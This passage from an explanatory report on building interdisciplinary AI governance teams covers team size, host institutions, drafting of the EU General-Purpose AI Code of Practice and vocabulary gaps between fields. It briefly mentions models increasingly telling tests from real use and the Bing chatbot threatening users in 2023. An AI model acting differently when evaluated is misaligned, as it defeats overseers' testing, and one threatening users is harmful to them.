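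This is probably the main danger of distance for a mixed team. A junior lawyer who is the only member at a remote site may only check the wording of clauses that the others have already designed. The team then loses the benefit of joint design, even though it still has members from different fields.

Another large study reached the opposite conclusion about recent years. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) analysed more than ten million teams from 1961 to 2020. According to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, remote teams have been more likely to produce breakthroughs since 2010, reversing the earlier pattern. The announcement attributes this to tools such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, which appeared at about that time, but many other things also appeared then. Carl Benedikt Frey is an author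 of both studies, yet Lin, Frey and Wu found the penalty in every period.

Evidence from after the pandemic is thinner. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, tracked 1.6 million preprints. They found that collaboration between institutions became more common after 2021, and that citations to preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 fell after 2020. They suspect that the loss of in-person contact lowered quality, but the fall was measured across local and remote teams together, and other changes in those years could explain it. Mo, Molléri and Fagerstrøm (2026), in *Productivity and Collaboration in Hybrid Agile Teams*, interviewed nine people in three Norwegian software teams that mix office and home working. Informal contact had declined, some members took part much less than others, and the teams had come to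 rely mainly on scheduled meetings to stay aligned. Nine interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but the complaints closely match the older list in Cummings's slides.

Better tools have probably made remote work easier, but not equivalent to sharing a building. The case for involving few institutions is weaker than it was in 2007, and it is strongest when a team is deciding what to propose.

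### Five people at one site, thirteen at four

Suppose a team has 26 weeks to draft the testing duty. It could have five members in one building, or thirteen across four sites, with four members at one site and three at each of the others. In both versions, the whole team meets for an hour a week, and each pair of members also talks for half an hour every two weeks. These times are assumptions, chosen to show how coordination time grows. The last column shows the larger team under a different arrangement. Each site meets weekly and its members talk in pairs as before, but only the four site leads meet across sites every week, and the whole team meets every fourth week.

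| | 5 people, one site | 13 people, four sites, everyone talks | 13 people, four sites, through site leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| Pairs split between sites | 0 | 63 | 63, of which 6 are in weekly contact |
| Person-hours of meetings per week | 10 | 52 | about 28 |
| Hours per person per week | 2 | 4 | about 2.1 |
| Person-hours over 26 weeks | 260 | 1,352 | about 720 |

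If everyone talks to everyone else, the larger team has 2.6 times as many people but spends 5.2 times as many hours talking. Communicating through site leads cuts those hours nearly in half, but 57 pairs of people then rely on someone else to pass on what they need to know. If all the engineers are at one site and all the lawyers at another, those pairs include most of the people the planner wanted to talk to each other. It is better to have an engineer and a lawyer at the same site, even if neither is the most eminent person available.

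The small team's other coordination tasks are modest: one shared draft, a named owner for each section and usually a single ethics application. The large team has to do all of this and also agree contracts between four institutions, settle who may use which data, find weeks that suit four calendars and record decisions so that absent sites can follow them. It also needs a rule for settling disagreements, because thirteen people will rarely all be persuaded. (Drafting processes with hundreds of participants need a formal structure of their own.)

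A team of thirteen can still be the right size if the proposal depends on testing at four laboratories, which five people could not do. But if eight of the thirteen are there to answer one question each, they could do so as consultants in a couple of hours.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Dividing tasks explicitly has the best support, since it was one of the two coordination activities that stood out in the 491 projects. According to the National Academies, the 2015 National Research Council committee similarly advised leaders to consider giving each location semi-independent tasks, to reduce constant electronic communication. Dividing the work too much, though, produces a report in separate chapters. A team can guard against that by giving every section an owner from one field and a named reader from another, who has to approve it. Having this reader is also an easy way to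 transfer knowledge, the other activity that stood out.

The evidence for spending time in the same place is somewhat weaker but more varied. In the 62 projects, bringing distant researchers together slightly reduced the harm from having many universities. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) found that, at conferences where organisers assigned scientists to small groups, pairs who went on to collaborate had spent 63 percent more effective time together than pairs who did not. A comparison of one conference's real schedule with alternative schedules strongly suggested that the time together caused the collaboration. The study offers little evidence about whether collaborations go well once they start. Combined with the finding that remote members drop out of conceiving research, it suggests spending the travel budget early, while the research question is still open. In the worked example, two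 two-day meetings would take the thirteen people about 416 hours, plus travel. Adding these meetings to the site-lead arrangement would still take less time than having everyone talk to everyone.

The case for a small core team with consulted specialists is mostly indirect. It rests on the pair counts and on the 2013 study, whose researchers suggest that smaller, more cohesive units may make better use of diversity. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) shows the limits of consulting. It compares visiting teams that had help from a large research facility's own scientists with teams that had none. Teams co-led by a staff scientist were more likely to produce novel work. Teams that staff helped informally, without being co-authors, were only as likely to do so as teams with no staff help. Co-leading may not be the cause, since promising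 projects may attract co-leaders. Even so, it would be unwise to expect a consultant to supply the central idea.

Hiring a paid coordinator has the least evidence behind it. The National Academies recommend that institutions fund administrative staff for science teams and that funders allow budgets to cover members who are not scientists, but they don't estimate how much this helps. The idea is plausible because the 2007 study found that multi-university projects lacked coordination. A coordinator can follow up with four ethics boards and keep the record of decisions. It is a translator's job to notice that the engineer's test no longer fits the lawyer's clause, and that often requires a different person.

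Funders can ask for these arrangements before funding a project. Cummings proposes that applicants justify the team's size member by member, and that complex teams submit a plan for integrating their work. He also suggests that funders randomly assign proposals to panels that either assess the justifications and plans or don't, which would finally produce some causal evidence.

### Early signs of failure

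The research above suggests some warning signs of failure, though no study has tested which ones predict it in governance teams. In the first month, the planner can ask each member separately who is responsible for each part of the proposal. If two people claim the same part, or nobody claims one, the team has not put the planned division of tasks into practice. Cancelled meetings are a worse sign in a team spread across several sites than in one that shares a workplace, because the dispersed team has few other ways to find out what has changed.

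Later signs appear in the draft. Comments may come only from the lead institution, a remote member may now only correct wording, or the lawyer's section may still refer to a test that the engineers abandoned weeks ago. It also matters if a contract or ethics approval is still outstanding when drafting starts, because the site waiting for it will fall behind, and most decisions will be made before it catches up.

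When a project is late, it is usually better to cut a section of the proposal, or to ask two members to become consultants, before inviting anyone else. Teams usually add someone instead, but Cummings cites research on other kinds of teams in which members judged poorly how a larger team would affect their work. A sixth member adds 5 new pairs of collaborators, and a fourteenth adds 13.

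## Choosing the host institution and who writes the proposal

The same team would probably write different proposals at a university, a ministry and an AI company, because the host institution affects which models they can test, which officials will talk to them and whether someone else can rewrite their final draft. No controlled comparison of hosts exists for AI governance, so the choice has to be based on individual cases.

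Six cases cover the main options. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes an academic project that built a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with technical staff. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out of a broad drafting process under independent chairs. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that makes no policy recommendations. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, placed six AI fellows in the US Congress. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a team inside a small AI company, where Jarvers is the AI governance officer.

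| Host and case | Who sets the question | Who writes the final text | Time | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University: AI Act toolkit | The researchers | The researchers, after comments from advisers | Two rounds of comments | Advisers from policy and industry | Usually universities and grants |
| Government institute: UK AI Security Institute | The government | Institute staff | Continuous | Ministers, and models that companies agree to share | Taxpayers |
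| Broad drafting process: EU Code | The AI Act and the European Commission | 13 appointed experts | Nine months | Companies, officials and civil society | The Commission, as organiser |
| International assessment: *International AI Safety Report* | Governments gave the mandate, the writers choose the content | More than 30 writers under a chair | About a year | Published research, reviewers from companies and governments | The UK government commissioned it |
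| Legislative fellowship: AAAS cohort | The member of Congress | The member's office | 11 months from a fellow's arrival to a bill | Legislators, agencies and companies | AAAS and its funders |
| Company team: AI startup | The company's management | The researchers and the chief technology officer | A 90-minute workshop, then a 12-month plan | The company's own product and engineers | The company |

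Only the work in the EU process and the congressional office involved writing rules, so the cases are better evidence of what each host makes possible than of which host works best.

### How the EU Code's drafting worked

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Legislators added this concept late and left the duties rather vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). European standards bodies may need up to three years to write technical standards, as Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank. In the meantime, companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the law.

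The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, each on a different topic. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts then drafted the code of practice. Participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and national governments followed the work through the AI Board, a body of member state representatives.

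In effect, the Code had a core team of 13 and about 1,000 consultants. Participants sent their comments to the chairs and never had to agree with one another. The work was also divided by subject, and the final Code has separately authored chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft. The 13 experts had about a month to read them and revise the text, between the working group discussions of the first draft in the week of 18 November and the publication of the second on 19 December.

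The process also ran late. The European Commission announced its start in *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024) and expected it to finish in April 2025. In March, the chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The final Code came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

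### What changed between the drafts

The two most contentious subjects were copyright and systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. Torchio and Goodgeri trace how the list of risks changed. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, traces a copyright measure on outputs that copy training material.

| Draft | Systemic risks | Outputs that copy training material |
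|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | A list of six risks | Measures for whole AI systems, which in practice would have required output filters |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | Two tiers: "systemic risks" and "additional risks for consideration" | A measure for models only, still about outputs that resemble protected works |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | The second tier becomes risks for "potential consideration" | A measure against memorisation |
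| Final, 10 July 2025 | No second tier, but signatories must analyse whether other risks, such as harm to mental health, are systemic | No measure against memorisation |

The tiers mattered because they affected which risks a company could treat as optional. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft left discrimination and privacy off its required list, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the end of the tiers but still want the Code to name discrimination.

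Memorisation occurs when a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. COMMUNIA reports that, in the last plenary session, a chair said the drafters were reconsidering the measure because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. A mixed team should find this kind of problem, but it emerged only in the third round. An engineer and a lawyer who drafted the clause together might have noticed it in the first week.

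The second draft of the code added concrete examples and performance indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a simpler structure, with two commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk.

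### Unequal access to the drafters

The AI Act gives model providers the leading role in such codes and other groups a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out. Critics complained that some companies got more than a leading role. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, which describes the same investigation, reports that civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform.

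In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. That month, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, Table.Media (2025) reported in *GPAI Code of Conduct*.

Most of these critics wanted stricter rules, so they had a motive to see undue influence. Torchio and Goodgeri think the Commission mostly managed the process well, though they too thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, which both advocate strong AI rules. Their most telling evidence is from experts in the working groups, who said the Commission was open at first but became much less so around the third draft.

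The final text doesn't show how much the companies' extra access achieved. It dropped the earlier drafts' protection for whistleblowers, a change Torchio and Goodgeri regret. But it kept external assessments of the most advanced models, which Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, had attacked on the grounds that legislators rejected them when negotiating the Act. Companies won some points and lost at least one big one, and they might have won the same points through written comments alone. A drafting team can still avoid most of the suspicion that extra access creates, with little effort, by sending each new text to everyone on the same day and publishing a record of every meeting.

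### Who signed the Code and where it stands

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. An older version of the European Commission's list of signatories has 28 names, and the version on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21. Eight names were removed and one was added, but none of the eight was a major model developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer is on either list.

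Signing the Code has practical benefits. The AI Office concentrates on checking whether signatories follow it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years.

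The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

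*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The same issue covers an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Parts of the Code still need explaining. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report combines legal analysis with practice from other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. Companies needed this guide 15 months after the Code appeared, which suggests that its drafters left the commitment less definite than the people carrying it out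 required. Companies have clearly adopted the Code, but its effect on how they build models will be much harder to establish, partly because some signatories already had similar safety policies.

### Access to models and to officials

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can offer technical researchers a staff and an access to companies' models that few university groups could match. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has tested some models before release, with the companies' agreement. Torchio and Goodgeri put its staff at 250 and urge the EU's AI Office to follow its example, especially by hiring technical experts.

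But a company that gives access by agreement can stop cooperating, so an institute that wants to test its next model has some reason to avoid embarrassing it over this one. The EU's AI Office now has access by law, which removes that worry, but it still needs people who can use the access. To help, the Commission has appointed a computer scientist from Oxford as Lead Scientific Adviser and set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

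Neither kind of access guarantees influence over rules. The institute's size and tests are easy to document, but a particular clause in a law is hard to trace back to them.

Fellows placed with legislators get no special access to models, but they work beside the people who write bills. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes how quickly a placement can happen. Wagstaff had spent 19 years working on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. AAAS interviewed her on 15 August 2023 and offered her a place three days later, and she flew to Washington on 30 August. The other five fellows had worked at places including Stanford University, the National Institutes of Health, Microsoft, Meta and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

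Wagstaff spent a year in the office of Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. She analysed AI bills, met companies and federal agencies, and trained other staff. She also listed ideas for new laws, and Kelly chose among them. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and run a public campaign. Kelly and a Republican, Mike Rounds, introduced it on 30 July 2024, 11 months after Wagstaff arrived. Congress did not pass it that session, and its supporters reintroduced it in May 2025 as part of a larger AI education bill. It had not become law when Wagstaff spoke about it in February 2026.

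This was a modest bill that placed no duties on AI companies and had sponsors from both parties, and it still stalled. A fellow can make a bill more accurate and help to find it sponsors, but has no control over whether Congress votes on it. There is clearly demand for the help. Wagstaff counts 36 AAAS fellows for about 90 openings in Congress. (Researchers have also run trials of lighter arrangements that match scientists with legislators.)

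### Official mandates and freedom to recommend

The *International AI Safety Report* shows how much independence a team can keep while governments take part. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) nonetheless state that the writers had full discretion over the content.

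The order of review helps protect that discretion. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to senior scientists, representatives of companies and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to include. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which rejected the EU Code.

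The drawback is that the report makes no policy recommendations, though this probably makes it easier for governments that would never agree on a rule to take part. A legislator can learn from it that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable, but won't find proposed legislation to address the problem. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

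University teams can recommend whatever they think is right, though officials may ignore them. Hollanek and colleagues consulted a board on their toolkit that included machine learning specialists, software engineers, a philosopher and a policy adviser on the AI Act. The technical members checked the toolkit's accuracy and whether it suited the way developers work. The second round of feedback alone produced 177 comments, while the AI Act was still changing. The researchers kept control of the text, including its explicit aim of promoting justice. A Commission drafting group would have had to defend that aim to every member state.

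Universities also produce broader agendas. The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden and Mila developed a roadmap for AI policy research from discussions at a November 2024 summit in Stockholm. According to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the roadmap's priorities include measuring the benefits and risks of AI and studying the needs of particular sectors. These are sensible research priorities, but a legislature could not enact them. A government can also ask experts to recommend principles and leave the drafting to legislators, as California did.

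Think tanks with technical staff fall somewhere between universities and government, because they can choose their own questions and often know the officials involved. Staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the forecasting group Epoch AI and several similar organisations helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*. This is some evidence of their expertise, but little evidence of how their own proposals fare.

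### Company staff and company money

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos offer the best argument for involving company staff. Their startup makes training and support software for industrial sites and employs about ten people in development and related roles. They extracted 14 requirements from the AI Act and, in November 2025, took them to a workshop with three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most management was willing to pay for. In small groups, the participants listed what they already did about each requirement and what else they could do. The whole team then rated the ideas by impact and effort.

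The results varied a lot by requirement. The Act requires certain systems to record events automatically, and the engineers already wanted such records to trace errors that customers reported, so one tool served both purposes. The product already told users when they were dealing with AI. But the developers called the benefit of formal technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They also could not work out what the duties on training data meant for a company that uses other firms' models. The simpler documentation template that the EU had promised small companies was still missing 18 months after the Act came into force.

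A lawmaker would want to know all of this, and an outside team would struggle to find it out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but seldom ones designed for a particular product or way of working. Larger developers also hold unreleased models and usage data, which Strauss and colleagues found outside researchers lack. The EU Code needed companies to sign it, so its drafters had to know what those companies would accept.

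The startup is a favourable case, however. Its management had volunteered to prepare for rules that did not yet apply to its products, and the study followed the changes for only eight weeks. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The participants had also been talking to a colleague whose job was to make governance work, which may have made them more positive. The team was deciding how to follow a rule, and letting companies decide what the rule should be is more dangerous because they can gain a great deal from a weaker one.

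Company money can influence a project even when no company employee takes part. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund the AAAS fellows. New laws would regulate these same companies. The funding doesn't show that any fellow favoured them, and a bill on consumer education would be an unlikely way to do so. But a fellow decides which problems to bring to a senator, and nobody outside the office can check those choices.

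Refusing company money does not make a team neutral, because governments want credit for successful policies and some foundations campaign for particular rules. Public money can also disappear. At the launch of the Umeå and Mila roadmap, Eltjo Poort of the consultancy CGI warned that opponents of AI regulation might cut funding by labelling the research "activist". Having several funders with different interests is safer than having one, provided none can choose the research question or block publication.

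Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos used safeguards that other teams could copy. An outsider helped run the workshop and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who has no connection with the company, reviewed the work every week. Staff could refuse to take part without consequences for their jobs. The company read the manuscript only to check for confidential information and could not change the findings. If a proposal would bind the company itself, it seems wise to go further and keep its employees out of the core team. They can still comment on a complete draft, as company reviewers do for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the team can publish those comments and its replies.

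### Matching the host to the task

A planner can use different hosts at different stages. For the duty to test AI models, a university or think tank could host the core team, because either can choose its own question and publish an unwelcome answer. Testers at a government institute could say whether the required tests work, and a company's engineers could spend an afternoon trying to follow the draft. A legislative fellow could then adapt the draft to bills that are advancing. A broad process like the EU's makes sense only when an official body has promised to use the result, since few people would read four drafts of a text that might never be used.

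No cell in the table is based on more than one example. "One case" marks a judgment based on a single example, and "no case" marks a judgment based on none.

| Form | Technical grounding | Political feasibility | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Good if engineers review the drafts (one case) | Unknown (no case) | Unknown (no case) |
| Think tank with technical staff | Probably good (no case) | Probably helped by contacts with officials (no case) | Unknown (no case) |
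| Government institute | Probably strong, because staff can test models (one case) | Probably helped by closeness to ministers (no case) | Unknown (no case) |
| Broad drafting process | Mixed: dropped a term it could not define in law, but still needed later guidance (one case) | High: most large Western developers signed, though Meta refused (one case) | Officially accepted as a way to show compliance (one case) |
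| International assessment | Thorough review of evidence, but no proposal to check (one case) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Legislative fellowship | An expert checks bills from inside the office (one case) | Sponsors from both parties (one case) | Bill not enacted by February 2026 (one case) |
| Company team | Good on which duties engineers can carry out (one case) | Unknown outside the company (no case) | Company began to act on its own plan (one case) |

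## Agreeing on the research question and the meaning of key terms

Every team needs someone to write down its research question. This is often the person who applied for the funding, and specialists who join later end up answering that person's question. If the question suits only one field, their work may be good but make no difference to the project.

### Who defines the problem

*‘We have opened a can of worms’* (2024) describes a project that social scientists joined late. Data scientists at a UK research centre had already won funding to build a machine learning tool to help human moderators find misinformation on social media. Social scientists at the same centre then proposed a joint study of its development. The two groups met regularly for the roughly eight months it took to develop the tool. They used collaborative ethnography, in which the people being studied help to interpret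 what they do. The data scientists explained their work, drew mind maps with the social scientists and corrected drafts of a joint paper.

The meetings uncovered three problems. The model learned from fact-checking organisations' verdicts, which the data scientists had treated as the truth even though they knew fact-checkers sometimes disagree about the same claim. Researchers in this area also compared models for medical misinformation with models for fake election news on the same benchmark, so a good score was weak evidence that a tool was useful. Errors could do harm by suppressing true posts or by letting false ones spread.

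The project's research question was already fixed. The data scientists accepted that the tool had problems but considered them outside the project's remit, and expected larger and better balanced data to reduce them. The social scientists did not think more data would be enough. The first technical publications came out on schedule without any of the joint findings. The collaboration did lead to a separate paper, a public release of the data collection code and a recommendation that developers publish each model with a report on its assumptions and limits.

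*Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which several disciplines shaped the research question from the first meetings. The project began in 2020 as an attempt to map research on AI ethics, with members from sociology, anthropology, philosophy and scientometrics (the quantitative study of scientific publications), among other fields. At the end, each member listed the moments when the project had changed direction. The lists partly overlapped, and the team traced every turning point to a clash between ways of working.

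| Subject of the clash | What happened | What the team asked next |
|---|---|---|
| What "interdisciplinary" means | Moats, a sociologist, had assumed it meant direct collaboration. Colleagues pointed out that a computer scientist can also write about ethics alone | What forms does interdisciplinarity take in this field? |
| Which papers belong to the field | A search for "artificial intelligence" and words beginning "ethic" found only 1,287 papers. A scored list of related terms found 5,455 | How can a map respect each discipline's idea of the field? |
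| What a map is for | Moats said he could not make a map that "works". He was looking for conflict between groups, while a colleague wanted general patterns | Can maps start discussions between researchers? |
| Whether the maps were right | Two focus groups of five to seven people complained that the maps omitted disciplines and important papers | What makes a map lead to a useful discussion? |

The argument about maps arose partly because Holtrop, an anthropologist, attended a technical meeting she would normally have missed. She could not tell the types of map apart and asked awkward questions about them.

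Joining early may have made the difference, but both accounts come from participants, and the projects differed in other ways. Most members of the mapping project worked on it part-time, out of passion and without deadlines. A team that owes a ministry a draft in six months could not change its question four times. A new question also isn't always better. The mapping team set out to describe a field and ended up trying to provoke debate within it, which might disappoint a funder who wanted the description. The misinformation project supports the narrower claim that once a team has promised particular outputs by particular dates, findings from another field are unlikely to change them.

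Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, cite an analysis of 774 AI cases that attributes many failures to a badly formulated problem rather than to technical mistakes. The way a team divides its work can also leave nobody responsible for asking whether the engineers are solving the right problem. For *The Shape of AI Ethics in Practice*, Jensen and Murthy conducted 30 interviews and studied documents from six AI development teams. One interviewee said that engineers "just try and solve problems", while "the social science team takes care of people".

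Technical members can be excluded too. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026) point out in *Reciprocal Collaboration* that humanities projects sometimes ask computer scientists to build a tool without letting them pursue any question of their own. They compare this to parachuting, because the expert drops in to advise on one part and has no say in the rest.

In a study of the duty to test AI models, an engineer might ask which tests best detect whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, while a lawyer might ask what test result would justify stopping a release. Answering the engineer's question could produce a careful ranking of tests, none of which gives a result that a regulator could defend in court. It therefore makes sense for a person from each field to write the question separately, before anyone submits a funding application, and to name who would act on the answer. If a grant has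 already fixed the question, people who join later should at least report before the first publication deadline, while some of the budget is uncommitted.

### Three kinds of trouble with words

Collaborators can agree on a question and still mean different things by it. McGregor and Thompson (2025), in *Calibrating collaboration*, studied this problem in computer security and privacy research. They interviewed five people from outside computing who had recently co-authored papers at leading conferences in or near that field: a legal scholar who also litigates, a social scientist, a journalism academic, a human rights expert and a user interface designer. They also reviewed earlier writing on collaboration in fields as different as biology and sports management.

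Their review distinguishes three kinds of vocabulary problem. A word may have a different exact meaning in each of two fields. A word may also have several looser meanings, even within one field, as "safety" does in AI research. A technical term in one field may also be an everyday word in another. To a statistician, a "significant" difference is one that chance would rarely produce, but a minister is likely to think it means a large one.

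The term "differential privacy" has caused trouble of this sort between computer scientists and lawyers. At a workshop on generative AI and law, it emerged that computer scientists use it for a mathematically provable guarantee about individuals' data, while lawyers understood it as a broad approach covering a range of privacy interests. In the mathematical version, a procedure M that adds random noise to its results is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

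Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the results reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee barely limits what the results can reveal.

Suppose a bill requires companies to use differential privacy when they publish statistics about their users. A lawyer might assume that this restricts what companies collect and how long they keep it, but the mathematical definition covers neither. An engineer would ask for the value of ε, which sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. If the bill doesn't give one, a company could choose 10, a weak guarantee, and still comply. The lawyer and the engineer could both approve the clause without noticing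 that they understand it differently, since each thinks they know what the term means.

Some disagreements that seem to be about vocabulary are about priorities or standards of proof, so defining terms would not settle them. The legal scholar told McGregor and Thompson that a court may need a different level of confidence than another field can reach. The designer wanted simpler software, but she learned to ask her security colleagues whether a process could be more "efficient", because they cared about efficiency.

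Five interviews are too few to show how common such problems are. Nobody from the computing side took part, and all five interviewees had collaborated successfully for years, four of them for well over a decade. The study is therefore better evidence of how experienced collaborators cope than of why other collaborations fail.

### Translators, trading zones and boundary objects

The historian Peter Galison's idea of "trading zones" explains how people can work together without first learning each other's fields. In a trading zone, groups with different theories and methods develop a simple common language for the work they share. Galison compared it to a pidgin, the simplified language that traders develop when they have none in common. A mixed team needs enough agreed words to decide what an employer must measure and report, but it doesn't need a complete theory of fairness that satisfies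 both philosophers and engineers.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea of boundary objects, of which the training compute threshold is an example. A draft clause or a table of test results can also serve as one if it stays stable enough for every group to recognise it. The maps in the project by Moats and colleagues had mixed success as boundary objects. They led the team to rethink its methods, but the focus groups mostly argued about what was missing. One participant, a philosopher of technology, still thought the maps had worked better than the reading workshops she had run, where discussion soon got stuck on details.

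Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with its practitioners. A translator usually has contributory expertise in one field and needs at least interactional expertise in another. A lawyer with interactional expertise in machine learning could not train a model, but would know to ask how hard the testers tried to make a model fail before accepting that it had passed the test.

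Translators are valuable because people often don't know what to ask. McGregor and Thompson's legal scholar said that without a translator, lawyers may not know which questions to ask or what is technically possible. Reading papers was no substitute, because a litigator cannot tell whether newer work has superseded a result. The scholar found working directly with a security expert invaluable, but putting the expert's conclusions into a form a court would understand was "an arduous process". The evidence for translators is testimony like this rather than comparisons of teams with and without one.

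Collaborators can also talk fluently while misunderstanding each other. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) call a word a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups interpret it in incompatible ways but each believes the others share its meaning. One of their examples is "learning". Training changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it is reasonable to say the model learns. People also say that a deployed agent learns from its users, but its weights normally stay fixed, even if it stores notes from earlier conversations. An official who hears "learning" might expect the agent to mature under supervision like a new employee, and relax the rules after a good first year.

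Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that such borrowed words contribute to governance failures, but their paper is a conceptual analysis. They acknowledge, for instance, that they cannot show that different words would have changed Microsoft's response when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The idea of a counterfeit boundary object is useful even if their claim about governance failures is wrong, because it gives a team a reason to look for words that nobody has questioned.

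### Whether structured dialogue helps

Structured discussion can help teams find such words. In the Toolbox workshops, which grew out of work at the University of Idaho, team members rate how strongly they agree with statements about research, for example on whether values have a place in it, then discuss the statements on which they differ. Evaluations have relied largely on participants' own reports and changes in their ratings, which can show that people found the discussion useful or changed their minds, but not that their later research improved.

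Evidence about other forms of dialogue is also thin. One of McGregor and Thompson's interviewees had trained alongside several other mixed teams in "design thinking", which starts from the problem and its users. She found it very helpful because nobody began with their own discipline's usual approach. Moats and colleagues cite an earlier study of computer scientists and humanities scholars whose joint project repeatedly ran into trouble. The project improved only after they explained their research to each other step by step, including what they meant by a research question and by quality. This suggests that dialogue can help a struggling project recover, but neither account compares teams that held such discussions with similar teams that did not.

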